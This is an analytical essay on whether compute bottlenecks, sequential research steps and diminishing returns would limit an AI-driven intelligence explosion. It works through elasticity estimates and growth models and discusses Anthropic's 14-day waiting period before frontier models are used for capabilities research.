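Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour makes up for a shortage of experiment compute. When an input gets cheaper, companies buy more of it, and how much more depends on how easily it replaces other inputs. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A fixed amount of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve if the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, but not if it is 1 or above.

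Their two specifications gave elasticities of 2.58 and −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

The input in the higher estimate is raw computing power, whose price fell sharply relative to wages. In the lower estimate, it is experiments near the scale of the largest models, which became more expensive because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper.

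A made-up laboratory shows how the same accounts can support both answers. It used to spend equal amounts on staff and compute, and now spends twice as much on compute as on staff. The price of compute has fallen to a quarter of what it was relative to wages, and the largest models need 16 times as much compute. The laboratory therefore buys eight times as much compute per employee, a large response to the fall in price, with an elasticity of 1.5. But that compute is enough for only half as many near-frontier experiments per employee, and each costs four times as much relative to wages. Measured in experiments, the response to the price change is small, with an elasticity of 0.5.

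We can't tell from the data which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the lower estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The specification with raw compute has better data. But if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed the estimate completely.

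The effect of extra research labour depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which Chan and colleagues think is unclear. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but they may learn little from them about what works at the frontier.

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine having 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most thought the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They suggested that AI could get more out of limited compute by catching subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and testing ideas at smaller scales. They disagreed about how much better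 AI could get at choosing experiments. One thought people were already good at it and that noisy results limited any improvement. Another thought a few experiments were far more valuable than the rest and that AI might find more of them.

The five researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. With 900 times as much labour, Greenblatt's rule gives a research speedup of about 42. Overall AI progress would then be about 28 times as fast, because the third of it that comes from larger training runs wouldn't speed up. The researchers' guesses are lower, as one would expect if compute limits progress more as labour grows, but so few guesses are weak evidence.

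### What a doubling rules out

If the elasticity σ between labour and compute is below 1, the ceiling depends on its exact value. Suppose that experiment compute initially has a weight of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's rule. With compute unchanged, unlimited labour could then speed up research by at most 0.45^(−σ/(1−σ)):

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Maximum research speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2x |
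| 0.5 | 2.2x |
| 0.7 | 6.4x |
| 0.9 | About 1,300x |

On METR's central estimates, AI had made software progress at Anthropic about 2.2 times as fast by October 2026. If experiment compute grew no faster than before, an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute well below 0.5 couldn't produce that speedup, and an elasticity of 0.5 would require practically unlimited labour. Davidson uses this to argue against some economists' view that extra labour achieves little unless compute accelerates too. But an elasticity of 0.7 is compatible with today's speedup and would still stop research from ever going more than 6.4 times as fast. Davidson had always found limits that take effect later the most plausible, so the estimates only slightly changed Davidson's view of compute bottlenecks.

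The argument against strong bottlenecks depends on whether experiment compute rose along with labour productivity. Davidson assumes that only labour accelerated, whereas Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have given its more productive researchers more compute for experiments. If AI made labour 2.2 times as productive and Anthropic supplied 2.2 times as much experiment compute as it otherwise would have, research would be 2.2 times as fast even at an elasticity of zero, so the doubling would not be evidence against a strong bottleneck.

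A limit could also appear later because some algorithms work well only at large scale. The transformer architecture, for example, which most language models use, greatly improves models trained with a lot of compute but helps small ones much less. If many important discoveries are like this, algorithmic progress could slow once training runs stop growing, however many researchers a laboratory has. Davidson counts METR's failure to find any foreseeable bottleneck as evidence against this, but the evidence isn't strong, because METR looked only a year ahead and training compute was still growing.

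### Steps that have to happen in order

Unlimited compute wouldn't make every additional researcher useful either. Trammell (2026) points out in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have made only one discovery. Standard growth models allow for some duplication but still assume that technology could advance at any speed with enough researchers.

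Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers joined it today, they couldn't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements, one after another. Some AI research must also happen in order. Each step of a training run depends on the step before, so extra chips allow more runs in parallel but can't shorten a single run indefinitely. Researchers also need to learn from one another's results before they can choose good experiments.

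Trammell uses the term "parallelisation technology" for tools that let more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Suppose a laboratory could run a million agents, but its tools could keep only 10,000 from duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of agents would achieve nothing until the tools improved. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, an explosion can happen as the standard models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, it can still happen but takes longer. If they improve too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

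Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen, but thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger constraint in the past. AIs doing research may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and start with identical knowledge, but copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. We can't learn much about this from current uplift, because coordinating three agents for every person is very different from coordinating a million.

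Ord identifies a related limit, the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date, as some models of an explosion predict, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Less extreme acceleration doesn't require this, but the generation time affects how abrupt it can be. If each generation needs a three-month training run, only four fit in a year, and the pace would have to grow about 1.8-fold per generation to multiply by ten in that time. Laboratories could speed up the loop by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far this can go.

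### Returns to research effort

Whether more effort keeps producing better models depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues summarise this in one number, r, the returns to research effort. They assume that AI does all the research, that better software enlarges the automated workforce in proportion, and that compute isn't a bottleneck. If A is the quality of the software, its growth rate is then

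(1/A) dA/dt = c·A^(λ−β)

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

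Suppose an automated laboratory doubles its software quality in the first 4.5 months. To keep the example simple, the growth rate changes only at the start of each 4.5-month round. With β at 1.01, the improvement in each round would be:

| Round | r = 0.69 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 2 | 1.7x | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 3 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 3.6x |
| 4 | 1.5x | 2.0x | 8.5x |

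The laboratory is fully automated in all three columns and has the same first round, so someone who measured only that round couldn't tell whether an explosion was coming.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data. The underlying averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, as in the last column. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the previous one. If the initial doubling time were 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, the estimates of r are very uncertain, and two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1.

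A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep that multiple below 2, and Ord assumes that λ is at most 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. One likely explanation is that compute was also growing rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from compute. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias themselves.

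Reducing λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 makes little difference, since progress would still be ten times as fast after about 23 months. Holding compute fixed could matter far more. If the historical estimates reflect labour and compute growing together, and labour accounts for 0.55 of their joint effect as in Greenblatt's rule, then r for labour alone is between 0.66 and 1.05. Over most of that range, progress would slow after full automation.

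Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a smarter AI researcher as several ordinary ones. If a brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can, better models would add more to research than the estimates assume. The historical data also measure research labour by counting paper authors, which could bias r in either direction.

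### How close current gains are to the threshold

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automation hadn't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. They relied on Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, which found that uplift grew about 9% per point on the capabilities index and needed to grow more than 15% per point.

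Later data don't clearly show that this gap is closing. The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff tripled between March and October. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's and rose throughout at 1.9 times its old rate of 13.6 points a year, it gained about 15 points over those seven months. Reported uplift therefore grew about 8% per point. That figure would be higher if much of the year's gain had already come with Mythos Preview, and staff polls are a poor measure of uplift. But on these numbers, labour grew quickly because the index rose quickly, not because each point brought more labour than before.

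Davidson also considers what follows if AI didn't cause most of the recent speedup. Some of the speedup came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which is evidence that research effort yields more than Davidson had thought. So anyone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour should raise their estimate of the returns to effort by more, since something must explain the faster progress. That seems right for recent returns, but future returns could be lower once the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out. And if extra experiment compute caused the speedup, research effort increased but its returns didn't.

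### Measuring progress with compute held fixed

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period helps separate the limits of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time. Researchers could also hold experiment compute fixed, then repeat the test with more, which would show whether scarce compute or poor coordination was holding the agents back.

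The groups would need to differ greatly in size. With compute fixed and Greenblatt's weights, ten times as much labour would speed up research by 3.5x at an elasticity of 1 and by 2.7x at 0.7, a difference that noise could easily hide. With a hundred times as much labour, the speedups would be 12.6x and 4.5x. For the same reason, a doubling at one laboratory can't rule out limits that appear later, while an experiment with thousands of agents might detect them well before anyone automates all research. The main weakness is that results from a small model might not hold for a large one.

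AI companies could provide related evidence without running an experiment. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. If a company published these figures alongside its gains in algorithmic efficiency, outsiders could see whether progress still accelerated when experiment compute grew no faster than usual.

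### Laboratories with unequal compute

Two laboratories with the same AI tools but different amounts of compute would provide another test. Suppose one has four times as much experiment compute as the other and the same number of researchers, and AI then makes the researchers at both four times as productive. If labour and compute have equal weights at the compute-rich laboratory, the research speedups would be:

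| Elasticity between labour and compute | Compute-rich laboratory | Compute-poor laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| 1 | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 2 | 2.3x | 2.8x |

If compute is a serious bottleneck, better AI should widen the gap between a laboratory with more compute and one with less. A test of this has to compare how much each laboratory's pace changes, because the one with more compute would probably be ahead even before AI helped.

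Chinese laboratories, which generally have less compute than American ones, are an imperfect example. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October 2026, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a score that an OpenAI model had first exceeded six months earlier. If that gap grew as AI took over more research, it would be some evidence that compute was the constraint. But American laboratories can also use stronger models internally, which would widen the gap whatever the elasticity, and laboratories that are behind can copy published ideas, which would narrow it.

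### Fourteen days without the newest model

Withholding the newest model from researchers would show how much it adds to progress, and Anthropic has promised to do this briefly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026 by the company's chief executive, called for laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself. As its own first step, Anthropic won't use each model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first.

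The 14-day wait that Amodei calls "an experiment" is a trial of a safety policy, not a measurement. Forecasters have estimated its effect if Anthropic kept it up until AI had automated research and gone well beyond that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting group's model and estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates assume how strong the feedback loop is, so they aren't evidence of its strength.

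The effect on the models themselves would almost certainly be too small to detect. If the new model would raise researcher uplift by a factor of 1.6, which is a large step, research would go about 1.3 times as fast with it by Greenblatt's rule. Researchers would then lose about three days of progress by going 14 days without it. If the index rises by 26 points a year, those three days amount to about 0.2 points, while the error in a single model's score can be a point or more. A 90-day wait would lose about 1.5 points, which might be detectable across several models.

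Anthropic could instead track measures that change within days, such as how many experiments researchers run and how large a task they delegate, and check whether these jump on day 15. But researchers might save up work for that day, which would exaggerate the jump. The wait covers only capabilities research, so safety researchers could start using the model immediately. If their output rose on day 1 and capabilities researchers' output rose on day 15, the new model would be the most likely cause of both increases.

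The exact rules of a waiting period also matter. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) discusses when the period should begin and which versions of a model it should cover. If researchers can use a slightly earlier version from the same training run, they lose very little during the wait. If Anthropic would normally test a model for ten days before giving it to researchers, a 14-day wait delays their access by only four days.

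Anthropic is making other changes at the same time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to work such as alignment. A slower pace in early 2027 could therefore have several causes, so comparing output before and after the policy began would be nearly worthless. Giving capabilities teams access at randomly staggered times, as in the trial proposed earlier, would avoid that problem. But to learn whether progress continues when labour is abundant, Anthropic would also have to vary the number of agents and the compute they can use.
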